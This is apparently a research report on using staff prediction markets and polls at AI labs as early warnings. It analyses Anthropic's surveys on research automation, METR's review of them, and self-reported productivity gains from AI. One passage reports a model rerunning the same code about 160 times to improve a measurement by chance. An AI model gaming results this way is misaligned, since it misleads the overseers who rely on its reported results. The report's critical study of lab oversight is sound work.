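Xanadu, a software company, is a less favorable case for these markets. Midas Oracle's *HISTORY* (2007) records that Hanson started a market there in May 1990 on whether the company's product would ship before the Chinese leader Deng died. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that employees had put the chance of success as high as 70%, for a product now well known for its repeated failures. The reply was that the market had moderated the insiders' confidence, and that more outside traders would have moderated it further. An AI lab's employees could doubt a plan that their managers defend, as Siemens staff did, or share the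 hope for it, as Xanadu's staff seem to have done.

### When a warning changes the outcome

The clearest case of executives responding to a market involved a hiring goal at Google. The company missed the goal for six quarters, as the staff's betting had predicted. In a speech that Cowgill and Zitzewitz quote, an executive then announced adjusted plans for the new team and "hard decisions" about what type of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire within the quarter.

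The executives already knew that they had failed six times. The market prices showed that employees had expected the failures, which suggested that the problem lay in the plan and was not just bad luck. It also helped that the remedy was cheap and didn't require canceling a product. A lab that learned its staff expected a safeguard to fail might have to delay a release, and we can't infer from a hiring decision that it would do so.

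Acting on a warning also worsens the forecasters' measured accuracy. Suppose the market price implies a 2% chance of on-time delivery, so managers cut features and the product ships on time. The Brier score for that forecast is (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, where 1 is the worst possible score. A colleague who had said 90% would score 0.01. Similarly, if a lab repaired its monitoring after a pessimistic staff poll and then passed the test, its staff would appear to have worried too much.

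One solution is to ask a conditional question, such as "If nobody changes the monitoring before September, will it catch at least 90% of the sabotage attempts?" Cowgill and Zitzewitz describe markets of this kind, in which the operator reverses all trades if the condition isn't met. A poll could likewise leave the forecast unscored. This keeps a useful warning from counting as a mistake, but a lab that responds to warnings will take longer to learn how accurate its staff are.

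### Why managers might not want to know

Microsoft's early adopters did not make the markets part of their business after the first trials. Berg writes that some schedule markets undermined management and that, in one extreme case, the company closed a market early. Everyone who took part could see the forecast, so bad news could become common knowledge before managers had a plan for dealing with it. Managers also worried that a forecast of delay would itself cause delay, and good project managers were reluctant to accept a schedule they did not control. Berg adds that people had no interest in the forecast when a project was on schedule and were too busy to use it when the project was late.

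Some of this resistance is about status. *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (Strumpf, 2009) points out that middle managers decide what information reaches executives, and may filter out whatever reflects badly on themselves. A market lets employees bypass these managers, which gives the managers a reason to lobby against it. The filtering also has a legitimate purpose, since executives can't read everything.

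Hanson found it striking that the schedule markets had been so successful yet attracted so little interest, and listed eight possible reasons. Several concern appearances. Using a market might suggest that a team was doing badly and needed help, and managers might want room to "fudge" what they told superiors, staff or outsiders. Others are more mundane, such as lost time, a dislike of new methods, or fear of leaks and insider-trading laws. More broadly, Hanson thinks markets expose hypocrisy and remove excuses. A manager who misses a deadline can normally say that nobody saw it coming, but not if the market price had implied a 2% chance of meeting it for the previous two months.

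Hanson also proposed choosing between the theories by working out where their predictions differ and checking those predictions against many cases. The cases here are too few for a proper test, but they help. If embarrassment were the whole explanation, markets on harmless subjects should have survived.

Hewlett-Packard's markets, by contrast, forecast sales rather than the success of anyone's project. Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott ran them twelve times between 1996 and 1999, with 7 to 24 traders each. Chen told BusinessWeek (2006) that they had been more accurate than the company's own forecasts in six cases out of eight. They still seem to have ended when the collaboration with Plott's university, Caltech, ended. Koch's markets, which were mostly about outside events and had a senior manager's support, lasted for years. In Berg's experience at Microsoft, a controversial market might not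 be repeated, which embarrassment can explain, but an uncontroversial one might also fade out, for some other reason.

### The advice to Upstart

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland originally wrote Samotsvety's 2021 review of corporate prediction markets as advice for a client, the AI lending platform Upstart. They recommended against internal prediction markets, except possibly in limited contexts. They were much more confident that companies fail to adopt markets than about any particular reason, and they also disagreed among themselves.

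Sempere argued that if internal markets were worth the trouble, companies such as Google and Microsoft would already be using them. Businesses buy machine-learning tools that forecast sales, so he doubted that they objected to forecasts in general. He thought the more likely problems were high overhead, poor performance and limited usefulness. A reader objected that software doesn't threaten executives' credibility, and that its forecasts are presumably not visible to every employee. Sempere replied that some of these tools predict project timelines and staff turnover, which managers are expected to forecast themselves. His reply doesn't address who can see the forecasts, and managers at Microsoft were hurt because their staff could see the market's forecast too.

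Yagudin worried more about damage to relationships and morale, and noted that Upstart was fairly small. Lifland was unsure what to recommend, but suggested starting with whatever took the least time and was least likely to upset people. Lifland and Sempere each later gave a 25% chance that the main reason for low adoption was something unrelated to their list.

#### Weighing the explanations

Direct cost alone seems a weak explanation for the closures. Yagudin and colleagues roughly estimated that the staff time spent on Google's first market was worth between $50,000 and $15 million, with a best guess of $1.5 million, or about $1,000 per trader. At Siemens, people placed most of their orders during breaks. The larger burden may be writing questions and maintaining the software, which usually falls to a few enthusiasts.

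A shortage of traders can ruin a market, but some small markets have worked. Siemens had 60 traders, Koch had 57 and Hewlett-Packard had fewer than 25. One commenter on the Upstart report says that Dan Schwarz, who created Google's current market, recommends having more than 10,000 employees. That advice makes more sense for a market that relies on volunteers than for one where a company picks knowledgeable people and makes sure they take part.

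The evidence on morale is mixed, but managers had more reason to be unhappy than traders did. A market turns colleagues into winners and losers, and they may start to care more about their own bets than about the project's success. Yet almost 90% of all the Siemens traders said they would take part again, even though about half had lost money. Berg also reports that people at Microsoft enjoyed having a voice.

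Weak questions and low decision value are two related reasons for the closures that are harder to dismiss. A question is useful only if staff know something about it, management is undecided, and the answer will be clear. Berg found that traders often knew little about the outside events with the highest business value. Groups with no existing forecast were unsure what to ask or how to use the result, while groups that already had one saw no need for another. Yagudin and colleagues suggest that a company might not notice even a 20% improvement in its decisions.

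Companies probably closed more markets because the forecasts were of little use in decisions than because of hostility. Most markets produced forecasts that no decision depended on, so they lasted only as long as somebody was keen enough to run them. Hostility mattered most for deadline markets, where the forecast was useful but embarrassed the person who had to act on it. Unfortunately, questions about a lab's safeguards have the same problem.

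### Google's two markets, and who still runs one

Google's first market began as a "20% project", which employees pursue alongside their main job. Bo Cowgill, one of its founders, and Zitzewitz write that the market was meant to inform management and to show employees that management cared about a goal. According to Yagudin and colleagues, Google never made the market a permanent part of planning, and it closed after its main advocates left.

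Schwarz started Google's second market in 2020. The company thought markets were worth trying again, which weakens Sempere's argument because it relied on Google having given them up. Most of the second market is confidential, though, so outsiders can't tell whether it changes decisions or has merely attracted another committed group of employees.

Elsewhere the enthusiasm of the 2000s has faded. One consultant predicted in Newswise's *bet on it* that by 2010 a tenth of Fortune 500 companies, or 50, would have disclosed that they used internal markets. In 2021 Yagudin and colleagues named 27 organisations that had used one, including several outside the United States, and found that most of the markets had been short-lived.

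A December 2025 press report described play-money markets at Google and Anthropic. At least one large technology company therefore probably still had an internal market in 2026, but the report does not confirm this. Meta's Takes app does not confirm it either, because its known questions were not about Meta's own projects.

### Which obstacles a poll would share

A staff poll avoids many of the difficulties of running a market. Nobody has to learn to trade, watch prices or lose points to a colleague, and answering takes only a few minutes each quarter. Having an outsider run the poll would remove some of the remaining obstacles, but not all.

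| Obstacle | Poll run by the lab | Poll run by an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Too few traders | Gone, but too few people may answer | The same |
| Colleagues win and lose | Gone | Gone |
| Good questions are hard to write | Remains | Worse, without knowledge of internal tests |
| Managers can stop it or soften the results | Remains | Much smaller |
| The organiser loses interest or leaves | Remains | Smaller, with secure funding |
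| Leaks and securities law | Remains, and grows if the lab publishes | Remains |
| Nobody has to act on the answer | Remains | Remains |

The biggest advantage of having an outsider run the poll is that a manager who dislikes the answers can't close it halfway through. Berg concluded that a market needs a patron senior enough to keep it open even if middle managers object. An outside organisation with its own funding and a fixed publication date could partly fill that role. It could also show the lab the results a week early, so managers have time to prepare a response. Microsoft's markets gave managers no such warning. The lab could also use the week to prepare excuses, but it couldn't change the results.

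The outsider would still need someone at the lab to explain which oversight test matters and which incidents the lab logs as serious. A question written without that knowledge may be as useless as the ones that failed at Microsoft. Independence also doesn't tie the forecast to a decision. The lab's board could do that in advance, for example by agreeing that if more than 30% of the safety staff expect the monitoring to fail its next test, the lab will repeat the test before it releases another model. Managers who skipped the repeat test would then have to explain why, which is harder than ignoring a poll.

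## Anthropic's staff survey on whether a model could replace a junior researcher

Few decisions at Microsoft depended on its internal markets' forecasts, but in February 2026 Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence for a published conclusion that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace a junior researcher. The conclusion was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

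### What the threshold meant

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, included a capability threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the lab's report on that model, calls this a very high bar. Doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not be enough, because a model would also have to work coherently for weeks, collaborate with colleagues and judge what mattered to the organisation.

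Anthropic had two reasons to care about a model that could replace a junior researcher. It could speed up AI development so much that the company's methods for assessing risk would no longer keep up. It could also be an early sign that AI was about to automate research in other fields, including dangerous ones.

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to apply a set level of security, which it already did, and to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. When it released Opus 4.5, the company promised to write such reports for all clearly more capable frontier models anyway, to avoid relying on close calls about the threshold. By the time of Opus 4.6, the survey therefore mattered more to Anthropic's public communication than to its obligations.

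### Why Anthropic turned to its staff

Anthropic had previously relied on automated tests. A low score is enough to conclude that a model can't replace a junior researcher, because the model has failed at tasks a junior researcher can do. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, because the tests consist of well-defined tasks that would take a person between a few hours and a week.

One set of tests used scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Any score below 0.6 ruled the capability out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Opus 4.6 still failed a few other tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but it scored too high on most of them for the results to rule anything out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 therefore bases the decision mainly on the staff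 survey, and concedes that the case for ruling the capability out was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

| Model | System card | Respondents | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 | 0 said it could replace a junior researcher |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | 0 said it could |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | 5 at first said it could already or probably would within three months; 0 after follow-up |
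| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | 1 said it already could; 4 gave a 50% chance within three months |

### The surveys before Opus 4.6

When Anthropic reported the Sonnet 4.5 results, it already described the survey as "a continuing evaluation". Seven technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and taking notes. Anthropic then asked them directly whether the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher, and all seven said no.

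Under the decision rule in the same card, Anthropic would consider the capability ruled out if fewer than half of the respondents said yes and their median estimate of their productivity boost was below threefold. For Opus 4.5, the company kept this rule and surveyed 18 people, recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool most. None thought the model had crossed the capability threshold, although two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats.

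Setting a rule in advance is good practice because it stops a lab from deciding what counts as worrying after seeing the answers, but this rule was lenient. It would have let Anthropic rule out the capability even if eight of the 18 respondents had said the model could replace a junior colleague. A few people usually notice a new ability first, perhaps because their work happens to suit it, and under a majority rule their answers don't change the result until most of their colleagues agree. Anthropic did say it would also consider respondents' comments on the model's strengths and weaknesses.

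### The Opus 4.6 survey, step by step

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as its heaviest users, because it thought heavy users might have work that was unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people need a lot of experience with a model to judge it well.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that supplies it with tools, memory and instructions). This was harder to answer than the question in the earlier surveys, because respondents had to imagine improvements that nobody had made yet. On one test of code optimisation, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one.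 Employees who had only used the standard scaffold could easily have underestimated what the model would do after three months of work on its tooling and scaffolding.

At first, 11 of the 16 respondents said a replacement was unlikely within three months. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible.

Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this. For example, some had said that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the original 11–3–2 split, but its summary states that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a drop-in replacement.

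Anthropic repeated this result in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it incorrectly wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic later told METR, which reviewed the relevant section, that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. The company had counted this person as a "no" because the respondent "was clearly answering something different" the first time. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a conversation, and one answer was missing.

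Anthropic could have reported five out of 16 and still ruled the capability out if it had kept its rule for Opus 4.5. Five out of 16 is 31%, and the median respondent reported a doubling of productivity. Both figures would have passed that rule. The company had dropped the rule without setting a new one, and wrote only that a model above the threshold should receive many "yes" answers across most or all of its internal domains.

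### What METR concluded

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey could not show that dangerous capabilities were very unlikely. METR had access to the questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, and other unpublished material.

Its most serious criticism of the form is that the lowest answer option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", was too broad. An employee who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 49%.

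METR also thinks the wording may have pushed people towards this answer. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after AI Safety Level 4, the level Anthropic associated with the threshold. It opened with a statement in bold that the answers would be a main input on ruling that level out or in. The main question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR accepts that a lab may tell its staff what a survey is for, but staff could also see from the label what answer the company expected.

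METR rates the wording, the follow-up and the small sample as minor issues, and the 50% option as a significant one. It also doubts, based on its earlier trials with software developers, that employees can accurately judge AI's effect on their work. METR gave none of these problems its highest rating, which is for flaws serious enough to change the report's main conclusion.

Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfectly designed survey. First, a model that did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results could accelerate AI progress enormously without fully replacing a researcher, because people would still choose the direction of research. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for automation in other sciences. METR thinks this is probably right but wants the company to argue for it explicitly, ideally by comparing how far AI has progressed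 in each field.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. Its own evaluations of the model helped persuade it, as did months of use without any credible report of the model automating a key field. Examples of the model's mistakes and other details that Anthropic supplied privately also helped.

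Much of this reassurance came only after the release, which was soon enough for a review in May but too late for the February decision on whether to release the model. Anthropic's survey was available by February, but it was too imprecise to be of much use.

#### The recommendations and the veto

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, more neutral wording, and a description of what access respondents had to the model and for how long. It suggested that Anthropic also publish measures that might reveal an acceleration sooner, such as its spending on AI research and improvements in the efficiency of its algorithms.

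METR expected Anthropic to respond to its review by correcting the statement about the missing answer and adding that the question had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a word the risk report had left out. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood in April and one that anticipated these corrections.

Anthropic could have prevented METR from publishing its review. A non-disclosure agreement let the company check the review for sensitive information, and the company also had a general veto while the two organisations were still testing the process, but it used neither power. METR was free throughout to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could at least have noticed a veto. Even so, a reviewer who needs the lab's permission to publish has a reason to soften criticism. METR hopes to limit the company's control to redactions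 in future.

### When a follow-up helps and when it misleads

Anthropic's follow-up was flawed because the company checked only the answers that implied higher risk. Checking strange answers is reasonable, since people misread survey questions, and the five respondents' other answers suggested that some of them had done so here. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, though it had read only summaries of the conversations.

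Suppose 100 employees answer, 30 of whom believe the model could replace a junior researcher, and one person in ten misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Three of the 30 then say "no" and seven of the other 70 say "yes", so the first count of "yes" answers is 34. If the lab contacts everyone who said "yes" and corrects only misunderstandings, the count falls to 27. This is below the true figure of 30 because the lab has corrected only the mistakes that made the model look more capable.

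When few people believe it, however, the same procedure improves the result. If only two of the 100 really think so, about 12 will say "yes" at first, ten of them by mistake. The follow-up then brings the count down to about two, which is correct. Anthropic may well have been in this situation with Opus 4.6. METR's later evidence supports the 11 who said "unlikely" more than the five who didn't, so the conversations may have brought the answers closer to the truth.

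That calculation assumes that people change their answer only because they had misread the question. An employee contacted by the team responsible for the decision may also feel that "yes" was the wrong thing to say. Even without any threat, they may not want to defend an alarming opinion to a colleague who plainly expects a different one. If a third of the 27 who meant "yes" back down, the count drops to 18.

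The follow-up also means the people running the survey knew who gave each answer. A properly anonymous poll would remove most of the pressure, but the lab could not then clear up misunderstandings. One solution is for the form itself to ask everyone whether the model can manage a week-long task without help, and to show each person any contradiction between their answers before they submit. It should do this whether they said the model could replace a junior researcher or said it could not. Several respondents reported that Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week's worth of junior work in less than a day, with some human guidance. If any of them also answered "unlikely", they should have been asked about that too.

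An outside organisation could also send follow-up messages without telling the lab who received them. It would be even better to contact a random sample of the people who gave each answer and publish the results from before and after the follow-up.

### What 16 answers can and cannot show

Suppose Anthropic's summary had been correct and all 16 people had said no. Some of their colleagues might still have said yes. If p is the share of similar staff who would do so, the chance that 16 people picked at random all say no is (1 − p)^16. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

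p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

The 95% upper bound on the share of Anthropic's technical staff who believed the model could replace a junior researcher is about 17%. If one in six held that belief, a survey of 16 people would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

The same calculation gives a bound of 35% for Sonnet 4.5, which had seven respondents, and 15% for Opus 4.5, which had 18. If the person who never answered the Opus 4.6 question had said yes, the result would have been one yes among 16 respondents, and the bound would have risen to 26%. A lab would need 59 respondents, all saying no, to lower the bound to 5%.

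Even these figures are a little too reassuring, because they are valid only if Anthropic chose respondents at random and the respondents formed their opinions independently. At Google, employees who sat near each other tended to make similar bets, and Anthropic's researchers presumably also talk about the models they use. If the 16 answers contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the bound would be 26%.

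The first answers, five out of 16, are also compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 59%, using a standard 95% interval. Either a small minority or most of the technical staff could have held the view.

These percentages describe how many employees would say yes, not how likely the model is to have the ability. If everyone at the company overlooked the same weakness in the model, they could all say yes and be wrong. All 16 people could also answer "unlikely" while each put the chance at 40%, which would be alarmingly high for a model the company was about to release.

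### How a percentage scale would change the signal

The effect of the answer options is easiest to see over several rounds. Imagine that the same 16 people assess a series of new models and, for simplicity, always agree with one another:

| Round | What each person believes | Result with Anthropic's options | Result with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 of 16 say "likely" | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 0 of 16 | 20% |
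| 3 | 45% | 0 of 16 | 45% |
| 4 | 55% | 16 of 16 | 55% |

With Anthropic's options, a reader would see no warning for three rounds and then suddenly a unanimous one. With percentages, the reader would see a tenfold rise between the first two rounds, when a board still had time to react. Real employees disagree, so the count would rise more gradually, but it still wouldn't reflect changes in opinion below 50%.

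The first Opus 4.6 answers also translate roughly into percentages. The 11 who said "unlikely" could have meant anything from 0 to 50%, and the three who said "likely" anything from 50 to 100%. If "already possible" counts as 100%, the average probability among the 16 was somewhere between 22% and 66%. The lower figure would be uncomfortable and the upper one would contradict Anthropic's conclusion, but we can't tell from the form which is closer.

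Most people can't reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and many will enter a round number when asked for a percentage. A lab should therefore not read much into a change in answers from 2% to 4%.

A lab could also score percentage answers for accuracy if it named someone in advance to decide, after three months, whether the model had become a drop-in replacement. Doing this for several models might show which groups of staff give answers that deserve the most attention.

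### Mythos Preview and the change of threshold

Anthropic handled the next survey more openly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reports that one of 18 participants thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. This time Anthropic did not contact them to clarify their views. METR had sent the company a draft list of its objections on 25 March, but there is no evidence that this prompted the change.

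Anthropic added that it suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had for Opus 4.6. Publishing the original answers is a clear improvement, but the company discounted the unwelcome ones without checking whether these respondents had misunderstood anything.

The results are surprisingly similar to the first answers about Opus 4.6, which is disappointing for an early warning, whatever the explanation. Five of 18 respondents gave one of the more worrying answers about Mythos Preview, compared with five of 16 for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a striking leap over its predecessor on many tests. Perhaps the leap was in abilities that matter little for replacing a researcher. Respondents still complained of poor judgement, weak checking of its own work and trouble with long, ambiguous tasks. The surveys are also too small, and their respondents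 and wording too different, to reveal anything but a huge change.

By then the question no longer matched Anthropic's policy. The company had adopted a new version in February 2026 and revised it slightly in April. A model now reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Replacing one junior researcher is a much lower bar, so even if all 18 answers had been "yes", that would not have meant that Mythos Preview had crossed the new threshold.

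Changes like this make it sensible to include the policy's date in a poll question. A separate threshold, for models with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, took over much of the purpose of AI R&D-4, so it would be unfair to say that Anthropic simply made its rules easier to satisfy. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview and several older models meet the sabotage threshold, so it published a risk assessment for Mythos Preview.

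The survey also became less important as evidence. Anthropic wrote that reports from internal users are "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". It now based its conclusion about automated research mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview in daily work, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to employees and observed how they used the model. In one of the failures the card describes, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments after it had finished optimising a program, mostly repeating the same code to get a better measurement by chance.

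Such examples are more informative than a count of 18 answers, and an official who talks to many people may well learn more than they would from a short questionnaire. But outsiders can't check the official's impression, and Anthropic admits that the basis for that impression is hard to explain. A published count at least shows readers that five people disagreed.

The public also learned the count late. The card appeared six weeks after employees began widely using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February.

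Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal blog, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe that the pace had doubled. If the company still surveys its staff for these decisions, the most relevant question is now whether the pace has doubled.

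METR's spring review shows why someone outside the company should see the questions and the original answers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

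## Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work

A model can reach Anthropic's current threshold for automated research by doubling the pace of AI progress. The fear is that AI tools will create a feedback loop, where each model helps a lab build the next one even sooner and the people working on safeguards have less time with each. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop, before progress becomes extremely fast. Many people who would be part of the loop share this fear. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, interviewed 25 AI researchers and writes that those at top companies worry about automating their own job more than any other.

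Lab staff who are surveyed about AI's effect on their work usually estimate their productivity uplift, meaning how many times as much they get done with AI tools as without them. These surveys take little effort, and they cover models that nobody outside the lab can use. Published test scores provide little information about this speedup, and labs' own research tests have mostly stopped being useful for measuring it. GovAI's list of metrics includes a survey of this kind, and Anthropic has published results from several.

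### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that its model Claude made them 50% more productive, compared with 20% a year earlier. They used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28%. Company records were roughly consistent with these estimates, as engineers merged 67% more pull requests (completed code changes) per day after Anthropic adopted its coding agent, Claude Code.

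The 50% average is less reliable than it looks. Respondents gave the figure for the previous year from memory, in the same sitting. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers in bands such as "0-20% more done", so the average can't be precise. Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including documentation and "nice-to-have" dashboards. Such work counts as extra output but may add little to research.

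The form also asked for each person's team, start date and number of direct reports, which together could identify many respondents even without a name. This hardly matters for a question about productivity, but it would matter if a lab added questions about safeguards to the same form.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much higher figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Technical staff estimated their uplift from the model at around fourfold, compared with having no AI. This was a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few huge answers than an ordinary average does. The card did not include the wording of the question or the number of respondents.

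The system card for Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, later described the survey at greater length. The survey was still about Mythos Preview, not the new model, as Zvi points out in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, the company polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

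### What a fourfold uplift could mean

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside could tell what the April figure meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out several things that an employee might have in mind:

| Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now with it? |
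| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times more employees, without AI, would the company need? |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Share of work done by AI | What fraction of the code, for example, did AI write? |

Estimates can differ widely depending on how staff interpret the question. A company with four times as many people is much less productive than one where everybody works four times as fast, and AI that does 90% of the work is usually far less useful than a tenfold speedup. An employee may also give the speedup for the tasks that AI helps with most, rather than for all their work. If AI makes coding four times faster and coding takes half the week, a week's work now takes 0.5 / 4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of a week, so the overall speedup is only 1.6 times.

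Serial labour acceleration is the strictest of these meanings, because it covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Greenblatt converts it into a pace of AI progress as follows:

1. Research output grows with labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power available for experiments.
2. If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, research goes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.15 times as fast.
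3. Research of this kind drives about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect.
4. AI progress therefore goes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.77 times as fast, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75.

This is very close to Anthropic's threshold of two, so the meaning of "fourfold" matters greatly. However, the exponents are educated guesses. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would put the pace of progress at 1.34 and 2.09 respectively, so the same survey answer could leave Anthropic well short of its threshold or slightly past it. The formula also describes only the immediate effect and ignores the tendency for further discoveries to get harder.

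Anthropic's conclusion was much less alarming. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it observed. In Greenblatt's model, a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough, and a fortyfold one would make progress more than five times as fast. His formula gives Anthropic's result only if the labour exponent is about 0.25, which would mean compute limits research far more than he thinks. Anthropic may have good evidence for a value near that, since it knows how often its researchers wait for computing power, but it hasn't published its method. Even a well-worded staff survey can't settle which estimate is right.

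Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x. Learning that it was actually 4x would have shortened Greenblatt's median forecast for the full automation of coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

#### The case for an outside survey

Greenblatt would ideally like a third party to survey or interview employees, managers and leaders at several labs and report the results. Anthropic did not seem very interested in doing such surveys carefully. A standard set of questions would also make results comparable across labs. Greenblatt adds that if Anthropic thinks its own poll mostly reflects staff mood, it should say so or leave the number out.

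Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from an unbiased sample. Their answers would be clearer, but people who study AI forecasting in their spare time may hold unusual views about it. A sensible compromise would be to ask a broad sample a simple question and the specialists a precise one, and publish both results.

### Self-reports against a stopwatch

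The best-known test of such estimates is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. For each task, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers were 19% slower with AI (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

These tools are long out of date, and the developers' inexperience with AI explains part of their error. But they had just finished the tasks and still couldn't tell whether AI had helped. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion, their uplift of 1.5 in August 2025 would shrink to about 1.05, which is almost no gain, but the fourfold figure from 2026 would still be about 2.8. There is no reason, though, to think the error has stayed the same size.

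METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, and concluded that the results were unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Both choices made the measured speedup too small. Developers also ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on one task was no longer a reliable measure of the speedup.

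METR concluded that recent models speed developers up, but warned that its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much, as quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Bowley criticises online posts that presented an 18% boost as the new finding.

A lab would also find controlled trials harder to run as AI becomes more useful and the results matter more, because fewer staff would agree to work without it. Surveys may gain influence simply because nothing else is practical.

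### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. It asked them separately about speed, meaning how much longer their work would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more their work is worth to their team or its leaders with AI.

METR gives an example of how speed uplift can differ from the increase in value. Suppose someone spends 10% of the week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 90%. The speed uplift is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, but if the website is barely worth having, the increase in value is close to zero.

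The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the medians for three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2. One of these questions also covered other years, and its median rose from 1.3 for March 2025 to 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys had been thinking of speed. To prevent this, the March poll covered only projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but we don't know how many of them noticed this condition.

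Even the value estimates may be too high. METR looked at seven people who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial well, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected.

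These results do not show what lab staff think, because METR does not report how many respondents worked at labs, and 37% were academics or PhD students. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so self-selection could be severe. METR would like someone to repeat the survey inside major AI companies.

METR also advises labs to ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers can see whether a faster engineer makes the whole project faster. But they may have approved the spending on AI tools and so have a reason to report that it paid off. A lab could ask both managers and staff and compare their answers.

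### What the merged code implies

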